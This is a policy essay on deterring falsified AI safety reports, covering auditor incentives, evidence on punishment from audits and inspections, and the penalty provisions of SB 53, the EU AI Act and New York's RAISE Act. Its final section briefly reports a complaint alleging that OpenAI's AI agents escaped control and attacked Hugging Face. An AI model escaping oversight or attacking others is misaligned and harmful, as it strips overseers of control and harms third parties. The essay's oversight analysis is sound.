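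Under a *bounty*, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call *vigilant incentives*, the government always pays the regulator, but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows what a regulator earns when the payment is 1.2 units.

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
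|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a regulator that invests in detection makes the companies in the bottom row act safely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the regulator collects it only when it catches someone. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, a regulator that invests in detection keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while one that doesn't has to return it. The payment only needs to exceed the extra cost of high-quality detection.

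The inspection agency whose bonus made it prefer a checking rate just too low to deter anyone had the same problem. The problem arises only if companies can see how good their regulator is. If they couldn't, a bounty would sustain some detection, but some violations would continue. With a bounty of 10 units, for instance, investing in detection would break even when about 17% of companies were unsafe. AI developers will probably learn a lot about an auditor's methods, because the auditor has to work with their systems and staff.

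Bova and colleagues also object to bounties because a regulator paid per violation may exaggerate or invent violations, and because hostility between regulators and companies makes it harder to agree on what the risks are. They warn that a bounty needn't involve cash, since auditors who win future work by publicly exposing companies have the same incentive.

### What vigilant incentives require

The government can take back a payment only if it learns what the private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume it always does, and they stress that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. This assumption is hard to meet for falsified results, because an accepted false report looks just like a true one.

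Suppose the government repeats one audit in five, using a check that catches four false reports in five. It would then discover 16% of what auditors miss, so the payment an auditor stands to lose has to exceed 6.25 times the extra cost of a good audit. If a good audit costs $550,000 more than a poor one, that payment must be more than about $3.4 million. Repeating half of all audits would lower it to about $1.4 million. These amounts make it worthwhile for an auditor to do the work properly, but they wouldn't stop a developer with $800 million at stake from bribing an auditor to stay silent.

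The other rows of the table show further weaknesses. If companies are always safe, a low-quality regulator earns more than a good one, so standards can slip until companies notice and some become unsafe again. If companies are always unsafe, good regulators lose money, and no regulator has a reason to be the first to improve. In the simulations, where regulators and companies imitate whoever is doing best, vigilant incentives make good regulators much more common but not universal.

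Paying auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, also avoids the problem with bounties. Auditors earn as much for confirming a true report as for exposing a false one, so they still have an income once developers become honest.

Bova and colleagues also compare their market of private regulators with a government that regulates companies directly and detects violations equally well. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when society would prefer them to take the risk. Private regulators do better on balance because they stop investing where they can't deter anyone. That advantage largely disappears for falsification, since the public seldom benefits from a false safety report. The assumption of equal detection rates matters more here, and it can't be tested within the model.

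### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Much current AI evaluation resembles the old system in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to confidential information typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

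They propose several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to developers, and standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the developer's, and developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An accreditation programme would certify auditors. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, would hold them to account. The government would approve that body's standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

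Gujarat already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing one's certificate, but auditors still hid most violations. This suggests that accreditation is unlikely to do much unless somebody regularly repeats auditors' work. There is better evidence for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors to their report work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI models. They know the subject well, but their employers could gain from wider demand for audits.

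Cooling-off periods are meant to stop developers from rewarding lenient examiners with jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that firms may prefer job offers to bribes because current regulators can see former ones being hired and learn that leniency is rewarded. They find that allowing or forbidding these moves based on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. A government might let examiners join a developer only if they had reported against it. Unlike a ban, this would not scare off every expert who hopes to work in industry later, but it could tempt an examiner to find fault with a true report.

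There is very little evidence from AI itself. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, their customers and investors, a regulator, and an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores. In one comparison, the evaluator becomes a company that sells developers extra attempts at a test, publishes only each developer's best score, and gives paying developers early information about how new tests are scored. Meta had something like the extra attempts when it privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

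In just two pairs of runs where language models made the developers' decisions, selling access slightly widened the gap between published scores and how well the developers' models served users. Market concentration fell in those runs but rose in 30 runs with simple programmed rules, and Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. They also removed the usual delay before scores appear, so extra attempts had their largest possible effect. It is sensible to ask how evaluators that profit from repeated attempts affect the market, but the simulation isn't enough to settle the question.

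### Government, accredited and developer-chosen evaluators

No study has directly compared how well the main kinds of evaluator detect falsified AI results, so the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| | Skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | May lack staff and fall behind the technology | Potentially the strongest, if the law compels developers to cooperate | No client to lose, but exposed to politics and to job offers from developers |
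| Accredited auditors | Can specialise and pool experts, but capacity is limited | Depends on the law or on standard terms | Good if someone else assigns and pays them, poor if developers do |
| Developer-chosen evaluators | Can be excellent, since developers can hire leading specialists | Sometimes deep, but on the developer's terms | Weakest, since a critical report may cost them the next contract |

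The main reason to keep using evaluators chosen by the developer is the access they get, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. They can be very useful to a developer that wants to find its honest errors. But a regulator trying to deter falsification should give much less weight to their reports that find no problems, because a developer with something to hide can choose a different evaluator or narrow the terms of the evaluation.

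Government evaluators face no such commercial pressure, but there may be too few of them to do every check. They are better suited to repeating a sample of the accredited auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Most of the sample should be audits that found nothing wrong. Repeating audits that led to an accusation protects honest developers from false alarms, but repeating only those would never expose an auditor that kept quiet about falsified results.

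This arrangement could pay for itself. Suppose 32 developers report a pass and the penalty is $600 million. With auditors as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system, the regulator would need about 29 checks a year to deter falsification, costing $286 million. If the reform worked as well as it did in Gujarat, 12 checks would be enough, and the regulator would spend about $140 million, including the cost of repeating one in five at full price.

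## Evidence on likelihood and severity of punishment

Under the deterrence condition, a regulator can make up for rare checks with a high penalty. Researchers have changed either the chance of punishment or its size to see whether people respond that way. They have mostly studied village officials, factories, ordinary criminals and students. These subjects differ in important ways from a few very large AI developers.

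Even in theory, raising the likelihood of punishment can deter more than raising its severity by the same proportion. With a 0.25 chance of exposure and a $600 million penalty, a developer falsifies only if it would gain more than $200 million. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to $400 million, while doubling the chance of exposure raises it to $600 million. The chance of exposure has the larger effect because a developer that is caught also loses its gain, whatever the penalty; if it kept the gain, the two changes would have the same effect. So people who respond more to likelihood than to severity may be calculating correctly.

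### Certain audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages in Java. In 2003, the villages were about to surface dirt roads with government grants, typically worth about $8,800. Officials in 283 villages, in areas picked at random, learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely examine their project. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

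Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They estimated that 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing in the villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. The estimated reduction is between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether related works count. The engineers finished before the final audits began, and villages that had already had a first audit did no better than those still waiting, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement.

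Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Olken finds that the auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually something like a missing receipt, which doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. If an audit produces enough evidence for punishment in only one case in ten, it deters only officials who would lose nine times what they could steal. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the certainty of an audit cut missing spending to about 6%.

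Officials also adapted to what the auditors could see. They overstated quantities but hardly ever prices, which anyone can look up. When they expected an audit, they gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. An AI developer that expects the regulator to rerun its tests would similarly have reason to switch from inventing scores to preparing its models for those tests.

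Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. Hundreds of invitations to public meetings raised attendance by about 40%, and anonymous comment forms drew hundreds of comments. But neither reduced missing spending significantly on average. The forms did reduce it when schools distributed them, because village leaders then couldn't steer the forms to their own supporters. An AI regulator that relies on whistleblowers should probably let employees contact it without going through their managers.

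We can infer little about frontier AI from the size of these effects, because a single false report there could be worth thousands of times as much as a whole village road. The reasons the audits didn't achieve more are more likely to apply, since a company has little to fear from an examiner who finds only incomplete paperwork.

### Higher audit risk in Brazil

In May 2009 Brazil's federal audit agency picked 120 municipalities by lottery and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Each of the 120 therefore had a 25% risk of an audit, compared with about 5% a year in the rest of the country. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) compares what auditors found in those 30 municipalities and in 90 others. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

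| What auditors measured | At normal risk | Change at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 (−25 to −5) |
| Households that health workers visited less than monthly | 50% | About 0 (−21 to +21) |
| Families receiving the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | About 0 (−6 to +7) |

The same increase in audit risk therefore roughly halved corruption in purchasing but had no detectable effect on the other two activities. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to what happens after an audit. Purchasing officials must document every step, so an audit can produce hard evidence against them, and they risk fines and prison. Clinic staff can deny patients' complaints that the clinic was closed, and at worst they lose their jobs. Errors in cash benefits were already uncommon, perhaps because neighbours and local administrators can easily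 see how a family lives.

The health result is much less certain than the purchasing result because its confidence interval includes large improvements. But the purchasing result relies on what the auditors found, and the data would look the same if officials who expected an audit had hidden corruption better instead of reducing it. (Olken's engineers made this less of a problem in Indonesia.) Zamboni and Litschig also can't rule out that officials postponed corruption or moved it to funds that federal auditors don't examine.

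An invented safety result is more like a corrupt purchase, because a developer required to keep complete logs will struggle to explain why it has none for a test. The argument about clinic hours is closer to a dispute over whether a model is "autonomous". More frequent checks should therefore deter developers from inventing results much more than from making convenient judgements, and a duty to keep records makes each check a stronger deterrent.

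The fall in corruption in Brazilian purchasing came mostly from procedures that let officials restrict competition and choose their suppliers. In those procedures, corruption fell by 19 percentage points from 37%. In open auctions, it started at about 20% and didn't change significantly. By analogy, a regulator has the most to gain from checking tests that the developer designed and scored itself.

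Such effects do not always last. Zamboni and Litschig describe a study from Puerto Rico in which audits just before an election cut corruption by about two-thirds, but the difference had disappeared by the time of later audits. They also cite a programme recording whether nurses in India came to work, which reduced absence at first but had become useless after eighteen months because administrators undermined it. An AI regulator deals with the same few companies year after year, so they would probably learn from a single campaign of checks when to be careful.

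### What random inspections missed in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, separate from the one on auditors' pay, shows that which plants a regulator inspects can matter more than how many inspections it makes (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The researchers worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, and the extra inspections went to plants in that group at random. Compliance improved only slightly.

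The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted. Duflo and colleagues used the trial to build a model of how the regulator chose its targets. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, but the weak response to the random inspections was observed directly in the trial.

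At that ratio, the regulator in the worked example could spend up to roughly $67 million of $100 million on finding out which reports to check and be no worse off. The full $100 million would pay for ten random checks, and targeted checks that achieve three times as much would give the same benefit for a third of the money. Duflo and colleagues find that even Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

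A new AI regulator shouldn't expect to choose targets as well as Gujarat's inspectors, who could learn from repeated visits which plants were dirty. Targeted inspections can also reduce pollution by making the dirtiest plants cleaner, even if those plants know the inspector is coming. But deterring developers that know they aren't targets takes some random checks, even if each exposes less falsification than a targeted one. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator may be able to check all of them and concentrate on choosing which of their reports to check.

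### Severity on the street and in the laboratory

Criminologists mostly think the likelihood of punishment deters crime more than its severity. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research, describes the certainty of being caught as a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Even very harsh punishment is a poor deterrent if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Police deter crime when they make getting caught seem more certain. Nagin's *Deterrence* refines this principle by separating the certainty of apprehension from the severity of what follows, which deters less effectively.

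This is a serious warning against relying on penalties alone, but it is weaker evidence about fines on companies. An impulsive young man may not care whether a robbery carries ten years in prison or fifteen, but a finance department can tell the difference between a $200 million fine and a $1.8 billion one. The finding about slim chances of detection seems more likely to apply to companies, since managers who are sure that no examiner will ever see the logs have no reason to consider the maximum fine.

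Laboratory experiments can compare the likelihood and severity of punishment more directly, by raising either one enough to increase the expected fine by the same amount. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2012) finds that an increase in severity deters more than an equivalent increase in probability, as expected if people dislike risk. Friesen acknowledges in a 2009 draft that this result contrasts with the research on real crime.

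Other experiments have had mixed results. In the inspection games described earlier, higher fines reduced theft even though inspectors became less active. But *Economic Experiments to Compare the Effectiveness of Punishment Severity* (Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee) finds that harsher punishment made no difference to the scores people reported for themselves on a five-minute quiz. The quiz is closer to a safety report than the inspection games are, because participants described their own performance and could exaggerate it. However, people exaggerating a quiz score don't consult lawyers or consider the effect on future business, as a company deciding whether to falsify a safety result might.

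Laboratory experiments and studies of real crime may disagree partly because of what people know. Experimenters often tell participants the odds of being caught and always fine those who are. Real offenders have to guess their odds, and a court may never impose the sentence set out in law. An AI developer is somewhere in between, since it can read the maximum penalty in the law but has to guess its chance of being caught.

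If the penalty for a false report is known and very low, managers who would never have considered submitting one may start to treat the penalty as an ordinary expense. A regulator has little to gain from taking that risk, because a very low penalty can't deter falsification however often the regulator checks.

### Inspections and fines for companies

Polluting companies are a better comparison with AI developers than burglars are. In *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, Hanna and Oliva (2010) followed American plants over time and found that they cut emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Plants in industries where cutting pollution is cheap responded more strongly. Similarly, a developer that expects a check may well repair a failed safeguard if the repair takes a week, but it is less likely to do so if it would have to retrain the whole model.

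Inspectors didn't choose these plants at random, however. If they tended to visit after an unusually dirty month, emissions might have fallen anyway. In a review of earlier work, Shimshack and Ward (2002) describe another case of selective enforcement, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency took fewer actions against steel mills that were more likely to close. A government might be just as reluctant to punish an AI company that it considers important to the economy or national security. Developers that expect this reluctance will discount the legal penalty, however large it is.

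Shimshack and Ward also report that both inspections and the threat of inspection reduced discharges from Canadian pulp and paper mills in the late 1980s. This agrees with the Indonesian evidence that people respond before the examiner arrives.

Direct comparisons of certainty and severity for companies are less common. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) describe their study of wastewater from American chemical plants as the first systematic one of its kind in environmental protection, and they call the earlier evidence mixed. One reason, according to Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021), is that enforcement outside the laboratory seldom changes at random.

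There are so few frontier AI developers that nobody is likely to produce a convincing statistical estimate of how much punishment deters them. But one well-publicised fine could have a larger effect than it would among thousands of factories, since every other developer would hear of it and learn something about how the regulator behaves. They would also learn something if the regulator dropped a strong case.

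### Reputation and the size of the company

Much of the penalty *F* may come from a damaged reputation rather than a fine. Suppose the $600 million consists of a $200 million fine and $400 million of lost business and delayed approvals. Doubling the fine then raises *F* by only a third, to $800 million, and deters developers that would gain up to about $267 million. Doubling the chance of exposure still deters those that would gain up to $600 million, because every exposure also brings the lost business and delayed approvals. If reputation matters this much, the case for checking is considerably stronger. *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (Mungan, 2017) also uses stigma, together with repeat offending, to reconcile the laboratory results with the view of criminologists.

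Drug trials provide some evidence on whether reputation restrains companies, since a good result can be worth a lot of money and regulators depend on what the company reports. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examined the p-values of about 7,600 main results in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one reported, and a p-value below 5% conventionally counts as statistically significant.

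Adda and colleagues found no cluster of results that barely reached significance at the 5% level, although earlier studies of academic journals had found one. This suggests that researchers were not nudging disappointing results past the threshold. It tells us less about outright invention, since someone making up a result could just as easily choose a very strong one.

They did find that companies outside the ten largest reported unusually many significant results in phase III trials, with an abrupt rise at the 5% significance threshold. These trials are large and expensive, and drug approvals mainly depend on them. The pattern suggests that the companies left some failures unreported. It didn't appear in secondary results, which matter less for approval.

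Companies also have an innocent reason to report more successes in phase III, because they drop drugs that did badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues matched trials of the same drug for the same condition across the two phases to estimate how much of the increase this explains. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Sponsor | Rise in share of significant results | Explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained |
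|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 | 18.5 | 3.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 | 7.4 | 18.4 |

One possible explanation is that smaller companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. But company size was not randomly assigned, so other differences between small and large companies could also explain the result. The method also assumes that a drug would, on average, do as well in phase III as in a comparable phase II trial. If smaller companies had legitimate reasons for doing better in phase III, such as improved trial designs, some of the 18.4 points would not reflect misreporting.

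OpenAI and Google may not behave like the ten largest drug companies, even though they also have valuable reputations and will need the regulator's trust for their next model. A large drug company has many products in development and can abandon one with little loss. A developer whose revenue depends on a single family of models has more at stake in each test, and in that respect it is closer to the smaller drug companies. Reputation also deters falsification best when the victims are customers. A business might keep buying a coding model even if the developer lied about a biological risk to other people.

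A regulator could look for similar patterns in AI safety reports, but it would detect only large distortions quickly. With 40 reports a year, a regulator that knew the true pass rate could probably distinguish an excess of 18 percentage points from chance within a year. Detecting an excess of 5 points would take about 400 reports, or ten years.

### When software does the checking

Software may eventually do some of these checks, so it matters whether people are more honest with a human examiner. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had participants privately observe a random number and report it, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Either a person or a machine might then verify the report, and a lie could lead to a substantial fine. Some participants knew how the verification worked, while others faced an ambiguous process.

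When the rules were clear, people cheated about as much with a machine examiner as with a human one. When the process was ambiguous, they cheated significantly more with the machine. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and behaviour split between complete honesty and claiming the maximum. People also cheated more when the machine was opaque than when it was transparent, which suggests that keeping an automated check opaque will not deter cheating.

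Each participant in the experiment made only one decision, and Protte and Mir Djawadi deliberately left out effects on other people. A developer can study an automated checker over many reports, so the developer has more chances to find weaknesses but also more time to understand the rules. A regulator could remove much of the ambiguity by explaining how the software selects and examines reports, without revealing the test questions.

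## What AI laws provide for checking and punishing

Laws on frontier AI determine the maximum penalty for a false report, whether anyone may check the report, and what the examiner can see. California and the European Union have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. For the developer in the worked example, the largest European fine is 600 times the largest Californian one for a single violation.

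### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 bans AI developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the ban to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The act provides penalties only for these large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under the act.

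The definition of catastrophic risk limits which false results the ban covers. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a model refuses to help human hackers may fall outside the ban, because a person would be directing the attack. An inflated capability score meant to impress investors would usually fall outside it too, though other fraud laws still apply.

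Unless the good-faith exemption applies, SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same cap applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document, doesn't report a safety incident or breaks its own framework. A developer with a bad result therefore faces the same maximum penalty under SB 53 whether it falsifies the result or leaves it out.

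### Who can check a Californian report

SB 53 gives no official the power to examine a model or order a test. Developers don't have to involve outside evaluators in their risk assessments, though they must disclose the extent of any involvement. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the act doesn't require it to verify their summaries of risks from internal use. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but has no similar duty to keep test logs.

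The attorney general can still investigate with subpoenas. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. These hires would help the office understand the evidence it obtains, but they would not amount to a programme of regular checks.

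The act relies more on employees. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections probably cover the people who run safety tests, who are often the only ones who would know that a published result is false.

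The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, notes that the act's whistleblower rules don't protect auditors or the outside specialists who try to break a model's safeguards. This is because late amendments removed contractors, whom earlier versions of the bill had covered.

### How the penalty shrank and the audits disappeared

The September analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. But the $10 million maximum applied to very few cases. The same committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), sets out the scale of penalties legislators had planned.

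| Violation under the July 2025 amendments | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, without a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing with such a risk, first time | $1 million |
| Knowing with such a risk, any later time | $10 million |

Under the earlier version, a developer that falsified a dangerous result for the first time would have faced the same $1 million penalty as it does now. The final law sets a maximum ten times higher for a developer that knowingly made a false statement without creating a serious risk. The cut lowered the maximum only for repeat offenders in the most serious category, and even $10 million would not have deterred the developer in the worked example, which gains $200 million from a false report.

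The more important loss was the audit requirement, which had been removed entirely by September. From 2030, the July version would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to make that judgment. The developer would have had to give the auditor any materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days of finishing.

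Even in full, it had weaknesses as a check on falsified results. The audit covered compliance with a protocol, so an auditor might have confirmed that a test took place without rerunning it. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. An auditor who broke the rules risked a penalty of at most $10,000, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit costs $300,000 or more.

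A predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences. The fines would have applied to models that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, not to false reports as such.

### The European Union's powers

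The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers to check general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

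Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or that refuses access for an evaluation or breaks its other duties under the Act. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them and document the results, so a falsified result would probably break one of those duties even if the Commission had never asked about it.

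The European rules can therefore penalize some honest errors. So can SB 53, but it mainly covers statements about catastrophic risk, while the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer on a much wider range of matters. The risk of a fine gives managers a reason to find out how their staff ran a test before they describe it to the Commission.

The Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. These evaluations are not random checks, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any particular share of models. A falsified report that looks complete and reassuring may therefore give the Commission no reason to look further. If officials decide case by case whether an evaluation is worth its cost, the high fine may only lead them to do fewer evaluations, as in the inspection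 game.

A separate maximum fine applies to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. For a large company, it is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, 1% is $200 million, the same amount it would gain from the false report.

### New York's law

New York also sharply cut the maximum penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, before it became law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version that passed the state legislature in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million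 for later ones.

New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incidents that don't pose an imminent danger. A specialised office may question a doubtful report sooner than a prosecutor with many other responsibilities would. But because the cap on penalties is low, the office would have to catch almost every false report to deter falsification.

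### The penalties measured against the gain

This table applies the deterrence condition, *a·d* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *F*), to the developer with a $20 billion turnover and a $200 million gain. A check catches four false reports in five. The developer's only losses are assumed to be the forgone gain and the maximum legal penalty.

| Penalty *F* | Legal basis | Necessary chance of exposure | Necessary checking probability |
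|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53, or a first violation in New York | 99.5% | Impossible |
| $3 million | A later violation in New York | 98.5% | Impossible |
| $10 million | SB 53's former maximum | 95% | Impossible |
| $30 million | Thirty violations of SB 53 | 87% | Impossible |
| $90 million | Ninety violations of SB 53 | 69% | 86% |
| $200 million | 1% of turnover | 50% | 62.5% |
| $600 million | 3% of turnover, the EU maximum | 25% | 31.25% |

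"Impossible" in the table means that falsifying would be profitable even if the regulator checked every report. Even with every report checked, a $1 million penalty would deter only developers that stood to gain $4 million or less.

These figures overstate how well SB 53 deters false reports, because they are based on the assumption that a developer loses its gain when its false report is exposed. The act contains no power to stop a release or confiscate the profit. A developer exposed a year after release could pay the fine and keep $199 million, so the fine would not deter it even if exposure were certain. In the European case, deterring a developer that kept its gain would require a 33% chance of exposure instead of 25%, and the regulator would have to check about 42% of reports.

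The European fine is also a maximum, and the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If it typically imposed a quarter of the maximum, or $150 million, the regulator would have to check 71% of reports.

A fine capped at a percentage of turnover is a weaker deterrent for fast-growing companies because it is based on last year's sales. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion could pay at most $30 million under the 3% rule, even if an early release was worth $200 million to it. In the example, the European fine can deter a developer only if its turnover is at least about $1.7 billion. Young companies hoping that one model will transform their business may gain the most from a false result and face the smallest fines.

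### Whether each day counts

A $1 million cap would be much less of a problem if each day a false report stayed online counted as a new violation. The penalty could then reach $30 million after a month and $90 million after three. Nolan writes that SB 53 penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the violation's severity and duration.

But the act caps the penalty for each violation and doesn't provide for penalties to accumulate daily. It also defines this violation as making a false statement, which suggests that the offence happens once, when the developer makes the statement. A court could disagree, but a developer planning to falsify a result could reasonably expect to pay for one violation or a few.

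A developer could more easily commit several violations by repeating a false result. It might state the result in its system card, repeat it in a press release and rely on it again in a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. If a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Even if the regulator checked every report, the penalty could deter the developer only if the developer had to make at least 50 separately punishable statements. A rule that counted a separate violation for each day until the developer corrected the record would raise the penalty more predictably and give a developer with second thoughts a reason to come forward early.

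### What a developer loses besides the fine

Customers, investors and courts can punish a developer far more than SB 53 does. The act leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can still sue under consumer protection law, and people who lost money because of a false claim may also be able to sue.

Suppose exposure costs the developer 1% of a year's turnover, or $200 million, in lost business. Suppose the developer also then has a one-in-five chance of losing lawsuits worth $500 million, which adds $100 million on average. With the $1 million fine, its expected loss if exposed is $301 million. The chance of exposure needed to deter falsification falls from 99.5% to 40%, so a regulator could deter it by checking half of all reports.

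California doesn't check half of all reports. If a false report is exposed only when an insider comes forward, and that happens for one in twenty, the developer would have to expect to lose $3.8 billion if caught to be deterred. That is 19% of its yearly turnover, and damage to its reputation is unlikely to cost it that much when the people at risk aren't its customers.

Losing market access could be a larger threat than the fine. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe and had to withdraw its models for two months, it would lose about $670 million, slightly more than the maximum fine. The withdrawal would also stop it profiting from the false result while the penalty was in dispute. But officials may be reluctant to order a withdrawal because it would harm customers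 who depend on the model.

### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it, saying the model couldn't work independently over long periods. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, rejected the company's claim that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that OpenAI knowingly misreported a test. The dispute mainly shows how hard it is to enforce a promise when the developer both wrote it and interprets it. A regulator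 could have asked for the proxy tests OpenAI relied on and run other tests, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this.

The attorney general's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, his first major case against a frontier developer, relies on older laws. He opened an investigation in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He may have chosen these laws partly because they let a court order a company to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

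The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If managers ignored the signs, they may have known that the company's assurances of strict control were false. A rule against knowing falsehood wouldn't apply if they were careless and missed the signs. SB 53's exemption might not apply in either case.

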